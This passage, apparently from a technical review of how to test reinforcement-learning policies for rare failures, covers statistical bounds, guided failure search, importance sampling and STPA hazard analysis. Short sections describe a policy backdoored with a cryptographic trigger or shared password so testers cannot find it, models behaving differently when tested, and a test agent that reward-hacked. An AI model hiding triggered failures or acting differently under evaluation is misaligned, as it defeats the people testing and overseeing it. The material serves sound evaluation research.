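| 10,000 | 90% | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.018 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000002 |

A million random tests would almost certainly reveal the failure in this example. But, as with the wet warehouse floor, the tester would still have to know how often the condition occurs in real use. The bound assumes the tester knows the two possible answers, 0 and 0.2, and only has to tell them apart.

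If the condition never occurs in the tests, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 no matter how many tests are run. An evaluator who tests CoinRun agents only on levels with the coin at the end is in this situation.

### Testers who choose their own situations

A tester who suspects a problem with snow does not have to wait for it to turn up at random. Srivastava gives a separate bound for testers who choose each query in the light of earlier answers:

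$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon)$$

The share in real use, δ, does not appear in this formula. With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.25 × 0.00001 × 0.9, or about 0.000002, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. An error of two in a million would hardly matter to most users.

The bound is small because the proof scatters the unsafe condition at random over all possible inputs, so every query has the same small chance ε of meeting it, whatever the tester's strategy. Users' inputs have the same chance on average, so a failure scattered this way is hard to find but also rarely does harm.

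A condition can be rare for a clever tester and common in real use only if the real inputs contain information that the tester lacks. Srivastava achieves this with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the policy misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. A tester who guesses has a 2^−n chance of triggering the failure per query, where n is the length of each part in bits. With n = 128, that is about 3 in 10^39. The deployment environment has the key, so it can compute a matching second part from the first and trigger the failure every time.

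The conclusion is much stronger than the bound for chosen queries, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that functions of this kind exist, which cryptographers widely assume but nobody has proved. The second is that the tester cannot calculate the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise, the tester could choose any second part, calculate the matching first part, submit both and see the failure at once.

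If the tester can't calculate the function, a simpler trick would work almost as well. The policy could misbehave whenever its input contained a long random password that appeared in all real inputs and in no tests. Both constructions defeat the tester because the policy and its surroundings share a secret. This is a realistic concern for a client who suspects the vendor of sabotage. Srivastava's paper gives a separate result for testers who have access to the weights.

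### Policies that nobody designed to hide anything

In ordinary training, nobody plants a password in a cart's policy or arranges for the warehouse to supply it, so there is no reason to expect such a secret. Srivastava says the bounds use worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models behave like this. The cryptographic result therefore doesn't show that a capable tester must fail against an ordinary policy.

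The bound for random tests is harder to dismiss, because it applies even when nobody has hidden anything. A car that nobody has trained or tested in snow may drive badly in it, and a developer who sells the car in a snowy region makes a rare condition common. The bound shows that the test results can't distinguish the two policies, but one may still be more likely than the other. If the developer has good independent evidence that the policy handles snow, the estimate can be much better than the worst case. Good scores in dry weather don't provide that evidence, because both policies would get them.

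When nobody has hidden the condition that triggers a failure, the choice of tests can greatly affect the chance of finding it. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the CoinRun agent missed the moved coin in 41% of levels. A tester who thought to move the coin would therefore have a 96% chance of seeing a miss within six episodes, while one who left it at the end of the level could run a million episodes without seeing the agent run past it.

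Testers can find it hard to think of the right feature to vary. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever suited her, which is what she wanted. Few testers in 2019 would have included a pandemic in their test cases.

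Even with a complete list of fixed features, a tester could not check every combination. If there are 30 features and each can take one other value, changing them one at a time requires only 30 new situations. But a failure might occur only when two or more change together, such as snow at night. Testing every pair requires 435 more situations, and testing every combination would require about a billion in all.

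Some features of an evaluation stay the same whatever tasks the testers choose. One is that the model is being tested, which isn't true in most real use. A language model that can tell the difference could therefore behave differently in tests and in use, even if nobody deliberately built in that behavior.

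## Does searching for failures work better than sampling?

Testers found the mazes that defeated good navigators and the attacks on KataGo through failure search, which means choosing situations likely to cause failures instead of drawing them at random. Failure search can find a failure within a few dozen episodes where random sampling would need tens of thousands. But the tester needs some indication of where the failures lie, and a misleading one can make the search slower than random sampling.

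### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

If an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, a tester can run it for days without learning which situations are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by using records of where the agent failed earlier in training, when it was weaker and failed much more often.

The researchers tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated racing car on tracks of varying shape, and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from various starting poses, and failed if the humanoid fell. For each training episode, the researchers recorded the track or pose, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. For the humanoid, they also recorded how much random noise the training method had added to its actions. They then trained a second network, the failure predictor,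 to estimate the probability of failure from the other recorded data.

To search for a failure of the finished humanoid agent, the researchers drew 10,000 random poses, used a predictor to estimate the probability of failure from each, and ran the agent only from the pose with the highest. If it stayed upright, they repeated the process with 10,000 new poses. For the car, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time. Running the predictor takes far less time than simulating an episode. All the poses and tracks came from the ordinary test distribution, so random testing would eventually have found these failures too.

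The table shows the expected number of episodes to the first failure, for the median of five agents.

| Task | Random sampling | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the random search would take 77 hours on average. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The researchers also tried a simpler method. They reran the finished agent from the starting conditions where it had failed in training, most recent first. This reduced the median for the humanoid to about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five humanoid agents passed all of these tests and still fell when started from other poses.

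### Estimating a failure rate from chosen tests

The tester deliberately chose difficult poses, so finding a failure in 33 episodes doesn't mean that the agent fails once in 33 episodes. Importance sampling corrects for the choice of poses.

Suppose the floor is wet in 1% of a cart's episodes, and the cart crashes in 10% of wet episodes and never on a dry floor. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so a tester expects one crash in 1,000 random episodes. If the tester instead makes the floor wet in half of the 1,000 episodes, about 50 will end in a crash. The raw crash rate of 5% is fifty times too high, so the tester weights each crash. The weight is the normal probability of the situation divided by its probability in the search, which for a wet floor is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 50 crashes then count as one, and the estimate is 0.1%, the true rate. This estimate is about as precise as one from 50,000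 random episodes, which would also contain about 50 crashes.

In general, the estimate from n tests is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here x_i is the starting situation of test i, and c_i is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it doesn't. P is the probability of that situation in the test distribution, and Q is the probability that the tester chooses it. The estimate is unbiased if Q is above zero for every situation in which the policy can fail, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate.

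An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the cart also crashes in one dry episode in 1,000, for a reason nobody suspected, making its true failure rate 0.2%. The tester's 500 dry episodes have a 61% chance of containing no crash, in which case the estimate will be about 0.1%, half the true rate. If one dry crash occurs, its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and the estimate rises to about 0.3%. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is now no more precise than one from 1,000 random episodes.

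Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the tester chooses each situation in proportion to P(x) times the square root of its failure probability. In the example, a wet floor is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as a dry one, so the tester should favor it by a factor of ten. About 9% of the episodes would then be wet instead of half, and the test would need 40% fewer episodes than random sampling for the same precision. Since the tester doesn't know the true failure probabilities, the researchers used the predictor's estimates. They drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability.

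They then counted how many episodes each method needed for a 95% chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate:

| Task | Random sampling | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

These savings are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because a good estimate has to account for every common kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Even so, they cut the number of episodes needed to estimate the humanoid's failure rate from more than its training took (under 300,000) to a small fraction of that.

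The researchers also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had not failed at all, so a tester would have had to pick one of them at random. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version that failed less than a third as often as a random pick would have. Picking the last version would have been a poor alternative because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

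#### Many crashes and a wrong estimate

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends importance sampling from the starting situation to every step of an episode. In the main test, a car turns left at an intersection while the tester controls a second car. The tester makes dangerous moves by the second car more likely and weights the results to correct for this.

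In one version of the intersection, the true crash rate was 6.3%. The researchers compared their method with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly shifts testing towards the cases that produced failures. The cross-entropy method provoked crashes more often than theirs, but its estimate of the crash rate was close to zero. They suspect that it had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. The number of failures a search finds is therefore a poor guide to whether its estimated failure rate is right.

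In a harder version, the true rate was 1.7 crashes per million episodes, and random testing would need about 1.8 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. The paper's method took about 1,000 episodes, and its estimates averaged 2.8 per million over five runs. The spread between runs was about as large as the average estimate, so the method gives the order of magnitude at best. The car under test followed a fixed rule at constant speed, so this is evidence about the statistical method and not about neural network policies.

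### When old failures are a poor guide

The failure predictor relies on the finished agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the probability of failure is a product:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

The first factor, g, is the difficulty of situation x, and the second, h, is the weakness of agent version θ. Weak versions fail often enough for the predictor to learn g. The finished agent fails too rarely for the predictor to learn h for it, but the search only needs g to rank situations. If the predictor gives the hardest pose a 10% chance of a fall and the true chance is 0.1%, the tester will still try that pose first.

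The method fails if the finished agent has a weakness that its earlier versions lacked. Suppose a cart learns to cut corners only near the end of training. Its earlier versions took corners slowly and safely, so the predictor will rate corners as safe and the search will avoid them. The search also cannot find failures outside the distribution it samples from. In CoinRun, a predictor trained on levels with the coin at the far end could not have led anyone to a level where the agent runs past the coin.

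The assumption seems to have held for these two tasks. The researchers measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, and the guided estimates approached those rates quickly, which they would not have done if the predictor had overlooked a common kind of failure. For other tasks, they suggest running random and guided tests side by side, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures.

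### What different searches need to see

Later methods use other sources of guidance, and a tester can use them only with the right kind of access.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use the same training records as Uesato and colleagues. Their tool, Indago, trains a surrogate model to predict whether the agent will fail without running it. Indago then takes one situation and changes it step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure, rather than drawing thousands of random situations and picking the worst. It can start from a situation in which the agent failed during training. For example, a parking agent may have learned to handle a car park where it once failed, but might fail there again if the car starts out facing the other way. On parking, humanoid and driving tasks, Indago found 50% more failures than the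 sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were more varied.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which searches through whole episodes using a genetic algorithm that combines and alters promising episodes over many generations. A classifier estimates which episodes are likely to contain a failure. To keep the number of states manageable, STARLA groups states for which the agent has similar Q-values, its estimates of how much reward will follow each action. On Cart Pole and Mountain Car, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. The researchers call the method "data-box" testing because it needs the training data, but a tester must also have access to the agent's Q-values.

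Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, find dangerous situations without using the agent. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their search program tries sequences of moves until it completes a level, and backs up whenever Mario dies. The points it backs up to are boundary states, where one move leads to certain death but another still lets Mario survive. The program repeats each move because the game can respond to it in different ways. If the rarest response has a 10% chance, 22 repeats give a 90% chance of seeing it.

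The testers then replay the moves that lead to a boundary state, hand control to the agent and see whether it survives the next 40 steps. The agent with the largest set of moves died in about 38% of these tests, and an agent that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10%. Some deaths occurred only when the agent took over slightly before or after a boundary state. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took days. The percentages are not failure rates for ordinary play, because the agent might never reach those states on its own.

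Another family of methods trains a second agent to make the first one fail. The best-known, adaptive stress testing, looks for likely failures, and engineers have applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, applied a similar method to a mobile robot. The second agent acts inside the simulator and earns a reward for creating danger.

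| Method | What the tester needs before testing the policy |
|---|---|
| Failure predictor, Indago | the starting conditions and outcomes of training episodes |
| STARLA | training episodes and the agent's Q-values |
| Boundary states | a simulator that can replay a sequence of actions |
| Adaptive stress testing | control over the surroundings during an episode, and a measure of danger |

A client who receives a sealed policy from a vendor can use the methods in the last two rows if they have a suitable simulator. They need the vendor's cooperation to use the methods in the other two.

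### When the reward is no guide

Many search methods use reward as a guide, on the assumption that a situation in which the agent scored poorly is close to one in which it will fail. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested this assumption in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using agents that rarely fail. In 100,000 random tests, their agents failed 226 times on Cart Pole, 164 times on Lunar Lander, 56 times on Mountain Car and 112 times on a simulated humanoid walking task. Each test used randomly chosen starting conditions, such as the speed of the cart and the tilt of the pole. The researchers checked that even the hardest starts were solvable, so the failures were avoidable.

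They compared random testing with five other methods. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzzers, programs that generate new tests by making random changes to earlier ones. Both favor tests with low rewards and look for unfamiliar situations. QD searches for low rewards across a range of behaviors. G-Model uses a generative model, like those that produce images, to create new tests. The fifth, Prior Random Testing, is the researchers' own. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repetitions.

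| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

On Cart Pole, the three reward-guided methods needed three to five times as many tests as random testing. Every successful run earns exactly 500 points, whether the pole barely moved or nearly fell, so the rewards don't indicate where the failures are. The methods still concentrate their tests in some regions, which are as likely as not to be the wrong ones. On Lunar Lander, the rewards were misleading because some starts in the middle of the range earned low rewards even though the agent landed safely.

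In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach the top of the hill, so slow successes score lower than quick ones. Reward guidance helped there because the failures lay in a region surrounded by slow successes, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests.

However, that figure does not count the 2,000 successful random runs that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz were given to start from. With those runs included, MDPFuzz would need about 2,100 tests on Mountain Car, nearly as many as random testing. At this agent's failure rate, a tester would find one failure on average while collecting 2,000 successful runs. The advantage is real only for a developer who already has the runs, for example from a standard evaluation.

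Averages over 20 repetitions are also typically off by about a fifth for random testing, because the number of tests before a first failure varies so much. The differences between random testing and the reward-guided methods on Lunar Lander could therefore be due to chance, but the difference on Cart Pole is much too large for chance to explain.

#### Starting with the hardest tasks

Prior Random Testing uses neither rewards nor any observation of the agent. Taking one input at a time, it places the next test as far as possible from the nearest previous test. This spreads the tests evenly and favors extreme values. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0.3 and 0.8. A test halfway between them would be 0.25 from its nearest neighbor, while a test at 0 would be 0.3 away, so the method tries 0 next.

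The tester can shift this preference towards the starts that seem hardest. On Cart Pole, those are the extremes, where the cart and pole are already moving fast. On Mountain Car, the researchers judged the hardest start to be at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so they rearranged the inputs to make the method begin in the middle.

The method needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. Its advantage on the humanoid is less certain, since chance could explain the differences from CureFuzz and QD. It was still more consistent there, as its slowest search took 1,461 tests, while the slowest searches by the three reward-guided methods took between 5,135 and 7,992.

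Some of the improvement comes from the tester's knowledge rather than the algorithm, since only this method received a hint about which starts were hard. A useful comparison would have given random testing the same hint, for example by drawing more starts near the extremes. The hint can also be slightly wrong. On Mountain Car, the failures lay to the right of the valley bottom, which helps explain why the method needed 444 tests there.

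#### Blocks and points

Lin and colleagues trained agents for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, using three algorithms per task, and ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent to see where failures occur. They found that block-shaped failures cluster in the hardest part of the range of starting states, in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. Point-shaped failures are scattered elsewhere, including among starting states that look easy.

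A tester who understands the task can aim tests at the blocks. To find the points, the researchers rely on evenly spread tests, which is slow. The gap in the braking network is a failure of the second kind. Tests spaced 5 millimetres apart would be certain to hit it. Covering 10 metres at that spacing takes 2,000 tests, a third of the number that random testing needs for a 95% chance of hitting the gap.

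A search that concentrates on known failures can miss others. Once QD finds a failure, it mostly tries small variations of it and so finds many similar ones. On Cart Pole, it found many failures but missed a separate group near the left end of the track, and the researchers think running it longer would hardly have helped.

The walking humanoid's failures could not be mapped because its starting condition consists of 47 numbers. Trying only two values for each would take 2^47, or about 1.4 × 10^14, tests. (The paper gives 10^11, but the mistake doesn't affect its conclusion.) A policy with a camera has far more inputs, and nobody can say in advance whether its failures fill connected regions or occur at isolated points.

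### Using cheap tests to choose expensive ones

All these methods need hundreds or thousands of episodes, which is practical in a fast simulator but not on a real robot. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) run many tests on a proxy that is easier to test, such as a simulator, and use the results to choose a few tests on the real target. They don't assume that a failure in the proxy is also a failure in the target.

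After each batch of target tests, they train a model to predict how badly the target will do in other situations. They then adjust its predictions with proxy results from similar situations. Suppose the model predicts an average severity of 0.5 for ten situations, and the proxy's average severity in the same ten is 0.4. In 100 more situations of the same kind, the proxy averages 0.6, which suggests that the first ten were unusually easy. If the researchers trust the proxy by half (β = 0.5), they raise the prediction by half the difference:

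$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.6$$

β is calculated from the correlation ρ between the proxy's results and the model's predictions. Even with unlimited proxy tests, the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², which is a quarter when ρ is 0.5 and only about 2% when ρ is 0.15.

The experiments fit this calculation. In nuPlan, a test of planning for self-driving cars, the correlation in dangerous situations was about 0.15. There, 32% of the target tests exposed a failure with the proxy and 35% without it, although the failures found with the proxy were slightly more varied. In KITTI, which tests a car's vision rather than its driving decisions, the proxy was a synthetic copy of real driving footage and the correlation was about 0.5. The proxy raised the share of tests that exposed a failure from 17% to 24%.

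The researchers also tested a real four-legged robot, which had to move at a commanded speed and direction. They used 2,000 simulated runs as the proxy and limited themselves to 30 tests on the robot, choosing the first ten at random. About 60% of the tests exposed a failure, compared with 50% for a competing method. For the most severe failures, the rates were 20% and zero. These differences are tentative because they come from only two repetitions of 30 tests.

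The quadruped moved inside a square of cardboard boxes, and a run counted as a failure if the robot's speed differed too much from the command. In the failures the paper illustrates, the robot came close to a box and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. This counted as a large speed error, but an engineer concerned with safety would probably want the robot to stop. The robot also ran its manufacturer's controller, while the simulation used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows little about how that policy would behave on real hardware.

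### A search agent that exploited its own reward

Huck and colleagues had trouble defining success for the search. They tested a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. Its conventional controller planned ahead with a mathematical model, and in most tests the robot also had laser scanners that stopped it when something came too close. The search agent controlled a simulated worker's walking speed and direction, and it learned to cause collisions through reinforcement learning.

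At first, the search agent received a large reward for a collision and a small one at every step for being close to the moving robot. It often learned to collect the small rewards instead of causing a collision. The worker would walk up to the robot and trigger an emergency stop, step back so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. Ending such episodes early reduced the problem but did not remove it.

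The researchers then changed the reward so that it depended only on the most dangerous moment of each episode. Repeating a moderately dangerous move no longer earned extra reward, and the behavior disappeared. The tests also ran between 19% and 61% faster.

With the new reward, the search caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it was not much better at finding different types of collision. The researchers sorted the collisions into up to nine types by features such as direction and speed. The search found more types than random walking in four of nine set-ups, the same number in four and fewer in one. One collision exposed a real design flaw, a gap between the areas that the laser scanners cover. Counting only collisions would have overrated the search, because many collisions can result from the same flaw.

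### A signal, a simulator and a definition of failure

Whether to search or sample depends first on whether the tester has a signal that separates dangerous situations from safe ones before the policy fails in them. Training records provided a very good signal for the humanoid, and knowledge of the task provided one for Cart Pole. If the reward is the only candidate, the tester can easily check it by comparing the scores of successful runs. If those scores are all the same, as on Cart Pole, random or evenly spread tests work better.

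A tester also needs a simulator or a test site in which to create the chosen situations. Search makes the simulator's accuracy more important, because it leads the tester to every kind of apparent failure, including those caused by errors in the simulation. The tester can identify these false alarms by repeating the test on the real machine. Failures that the simulator leaves out are a worse problem, because no search inside it can find them. For example, if the simulated floor is always dry, a search can't reveal that the machine skids on wet floors.

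A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n clean episodes applies only to random tests, so it doesn't hold for 1,000 chosen tests without a failure. Those tests are reassuring only if the search would have found a failure if one existed. A tester can check this by first running the search on policies with known failures, including some scattered ones.

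Someone has to define what counts as a failure before the search begins. Huck and colleagues, for instance, had to decide that a worker who walks into a stationary robot has not exposed a fault in the robot. A criterion can also be too narrow. If it covers only collisions, the search will overlook near misses.

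## Can a structured hazard analysis find what test scores hide?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a widely used engineering method for deciding what counts as dangerous before anyone runs a test. It grew out of an accident model that Nancy Leveson described in the 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. STPA starts from the harm to prevent, so it can draw attention to hazards that a success rate leaves out. It works well for listing what a neural network policy must not do, but it is much weaker at explaining when or why the policy would do it.

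Leveson's model treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, which can happen even if no part breaks. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software treated these signals as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements.

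### From losses to safety requirements

The handbook explains the method using an airliner's automatic brake controller. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them, such as the aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground. They then rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, in this case that the aircraft must keep its distance from those objects.

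They then draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. The flight crew is at the top, the brake controller below it and the wheel brakes at the bottom. Commands go down, and feedback such as wheel speed comes back up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which picks its actions, and a process model, its internal picture of what it controls.

Next, the analysts check every command for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to brake after landing, brake during takeoff, start braking too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed enough. The handbook calls these four types provably complete, but the proof covers only the types, and the analysts still have to think of each context, such as "during takeoff",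 themselves.

For each unsafe action, the analysts write loss scenarios explaining how it could happen. For example, the controller might fail to brake because its process model still represents the aircraft as airborne. This could happen on a wet runway, where the wheels slide over the water and turn too slowly to indicate a landing. The analysts use the scenarios to derive safety requirements, such as that braking must start within a set time of touchdown even on a wet runway.

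Analysts include an unsafe action even if it seems unlikely or a backup system exists to catch it. Unlike a fault tree, the analysis assigns no frequencies, so it cannot produce a failure rate.

### A policy without separate parts

According to the handbook, an analysis can begin with just one controller, one command and one controlled process. A warehouse cart with a neural network policy meets this minimum, and an analyst can easily write down that the policy must brake when a worker steps into the aisle.

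The loss scenarios are the difficult step because, as with fault trees, the analyst needs separate parts to examine. The network may contain something like a distance estimate, but nobody has labelled it, so the analyst cannot tell a wrong process model from a wrong control algorithm.

Senczyszyn and colleagues identify scale as a second difficulty. Without separate control elements, the analyst would have to consider every combination of state and action, which quickly becomes impossible when both vary continuously. A drone policy also issues a stream of small commands, none of which means "avoid the tree" by itself.

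### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the control structure with the phases of a mission. Analysts can find the phases by splitting successful missions by time, grouping states that produce similar network activity, or asking experts. They train the policy on the whole mission but test it on each phase separately. A phase such as obstacle avoidance then takes the place of a command, and the analysts consider the four ways it could be unsafe.

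The analysts run experiments instead of reasoning about the controller's internal parts. They test the policy under a grid of disturbances, including noisy or delayed sensors, a partly blocked view, slow motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles, and check which ones are associated with failures. They use the results to restrict where the policy may operate, or to change the reward and the training scenarios. Then they test the retrained policy again.

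The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest. Under the operating requirements, it had to fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. The losses to avoid were injury, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. The three hazards were violating the minimum separation, not reaching the destination and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre.

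The policy trained for 20 million steps with one reward for the whole mission. The researchers divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, but reported results only for obstacle avoidance. They identified four unsafe control actions for that phase:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | does not avoid a critical obstacle as it approaches | separation |
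| Provided wrongly | makes an avoiding manoeuvre when there is no obstacle | excessive manoeuvre |
| Wrong timing | starts avoiding the obstacle too late | separation |
| Wrong duration or size | avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance | separation |

In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach a target the same distance beyond it. The table shows how often it succeeded. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, calculated as for any random test and assuming 20 episodes per condition.

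| Condition | Success rate | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% | 22% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% | 65% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% | 78% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% | 28% |

The most important result comes from the first row, the baseline mentioned at the start, in which every episode succeeded but the drone broke its minimum separation of 0.25 metres. The researchers noticed because they had listed separation as a hazard and tracked it alongside the success rate. The limit came from the operating requirements, so a careful tester could have tracked it without STPA, but the analysis made measuring it a required part of the test.

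An earlier account of the study differs on this point. The slides *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, September 2025) give the same success rates of 100%, 90% and 55% for what appear to be the same three conditions, but label the baseline "Minimum Separation Maintained". The 2026 paper is the fuller account, but neither source gives the drone's closest distances in numbers, which would have settled the matter.

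### How far the drone results go

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their own analysis contradicts this, because the policy violated the minimum separation even without wind, and a gust at the wrong moment could have turned that violation into a collision.

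Even if only collisions mattered, the evidence for this conclusion would be weak. After one failure in 20 episodes, the failure rate in a wind of 4.5 metres per second could still be about 22%. Evidence that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 episodes without a failure. At 1,000 steps each, these would add 300,000 steps to the 20 million that the researchers used for training. The researchers also tested no wind speeds between 4.5 and 9 metres per second. The observed failure rate rose from 5% to 45% between those two speeds, so the results don't show where the policy starts to become unreliable.

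Strong wind had a clear effect despite the small samples. If wind made no difference, a split as uneven as one failure against nine would occur less than 1% of the time. It is unclear whether the extra trees had an effect, because the two failures would both fall in the three-tree episodes about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

According to the paper, the researchers added wind to the training, along with a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but the results are left for later work. The 2025 slides report that training with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, but they give no separation figures for the retrained policy.

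#### Unknown hazards

The drone study measured how often a known hazard led to failure under known conditions, although the paper presents RL-STPA as a way to discover unknown hazards. The researchers had named the separation hazard before any test, and wind was on their list of disturbances. The measurement is useful, but the method would miss a failure that depends on something the analysts did not think to vary, just as an ordinary test would. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss rare cases and cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario.

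The reported tests also left parts of the analysis unexamined. They varied the wind or the number of trees, but never both together. Every test included an obstacle, so none was suited to finding the second unsafe action, which is making an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle. The researchers attributed most of the failures to avoidance that was too weak or too strong. This describes the drone's error but doesn't explain its cause, as a loss scenario should.

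In its criticism of older methods, the handbook explains that dividing a system into parts works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does within the whole. Testing the phases separately relies on this assumption, which may not hold. In the test, the drone always starts at the same distance from the tree. On a full mission, it arrives with whatever speed, tilt and heading its earlier decisions produced, and some of these may be much harder to handle.

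### Analyzing the safeguards instead

Another way to deal with an opaque policy is to assume nothing about how it will behave. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that policies trained by deep reinforcement learning first flew in July 2023. The team assumed that the policy "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it would be enough.

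The aircraft had limiters that kept each command from the policy within a permitted range. The team found that the limiters would let through unsafe combinations of individually permitted commands. The limiters also did not account for earlier commands, so they could not stop the policy from swinging the controls back and forth by growing amounts. A separate mechanism switched the policy off if the aircraft went beyond set altitudes or speeds. The team could not easily change those settings, so the only way to test the mechanism was to fly the aircraft to its real limits.

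The remote pilot's display was also a problem. It showed whether the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but the policy was not always in control in that mode. The abstract of an earlier paper on the same work, published in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, calls the possible confusion over who was flying potentially catastrophic. Even the scripted manoeuvre for handing control back to the human introduced new risks.

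The team did this work after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, so STPA found real gaps that those assessments had left. This is better evidence for the method than the drone study offers. However, the people assessing the method had a stake in it, since Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and nobody gave a second team the same time to look for problems in another way. All the findings also concern the equipment and people around the policy, and they do not identify which situations would make the policy issue a dangerous combination of commands.

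#### A filter on the policy's actions

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, used STPA at an earlier stage, to set requirements for a flight test that was still hypothetical. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter would check each of its actions and change any that could lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of the test area:

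$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i + \alpha(h_i) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

u_policy is the action the network outputs, and u_safe is the closest action to it that meets every safety condition. Each h_i is a safety margin that must stay above zero, and ḣ_i is the rate at which it changes. The function α lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. For example, if a cart has 4 metres to spare before it reaches its minimum distance from a shelf, and α is half the margin per second, the cart may approach at up to 2 metres per second. If the network outputs 3, the filter sends 2. With 1 metre to spare, the limit is 0.5.

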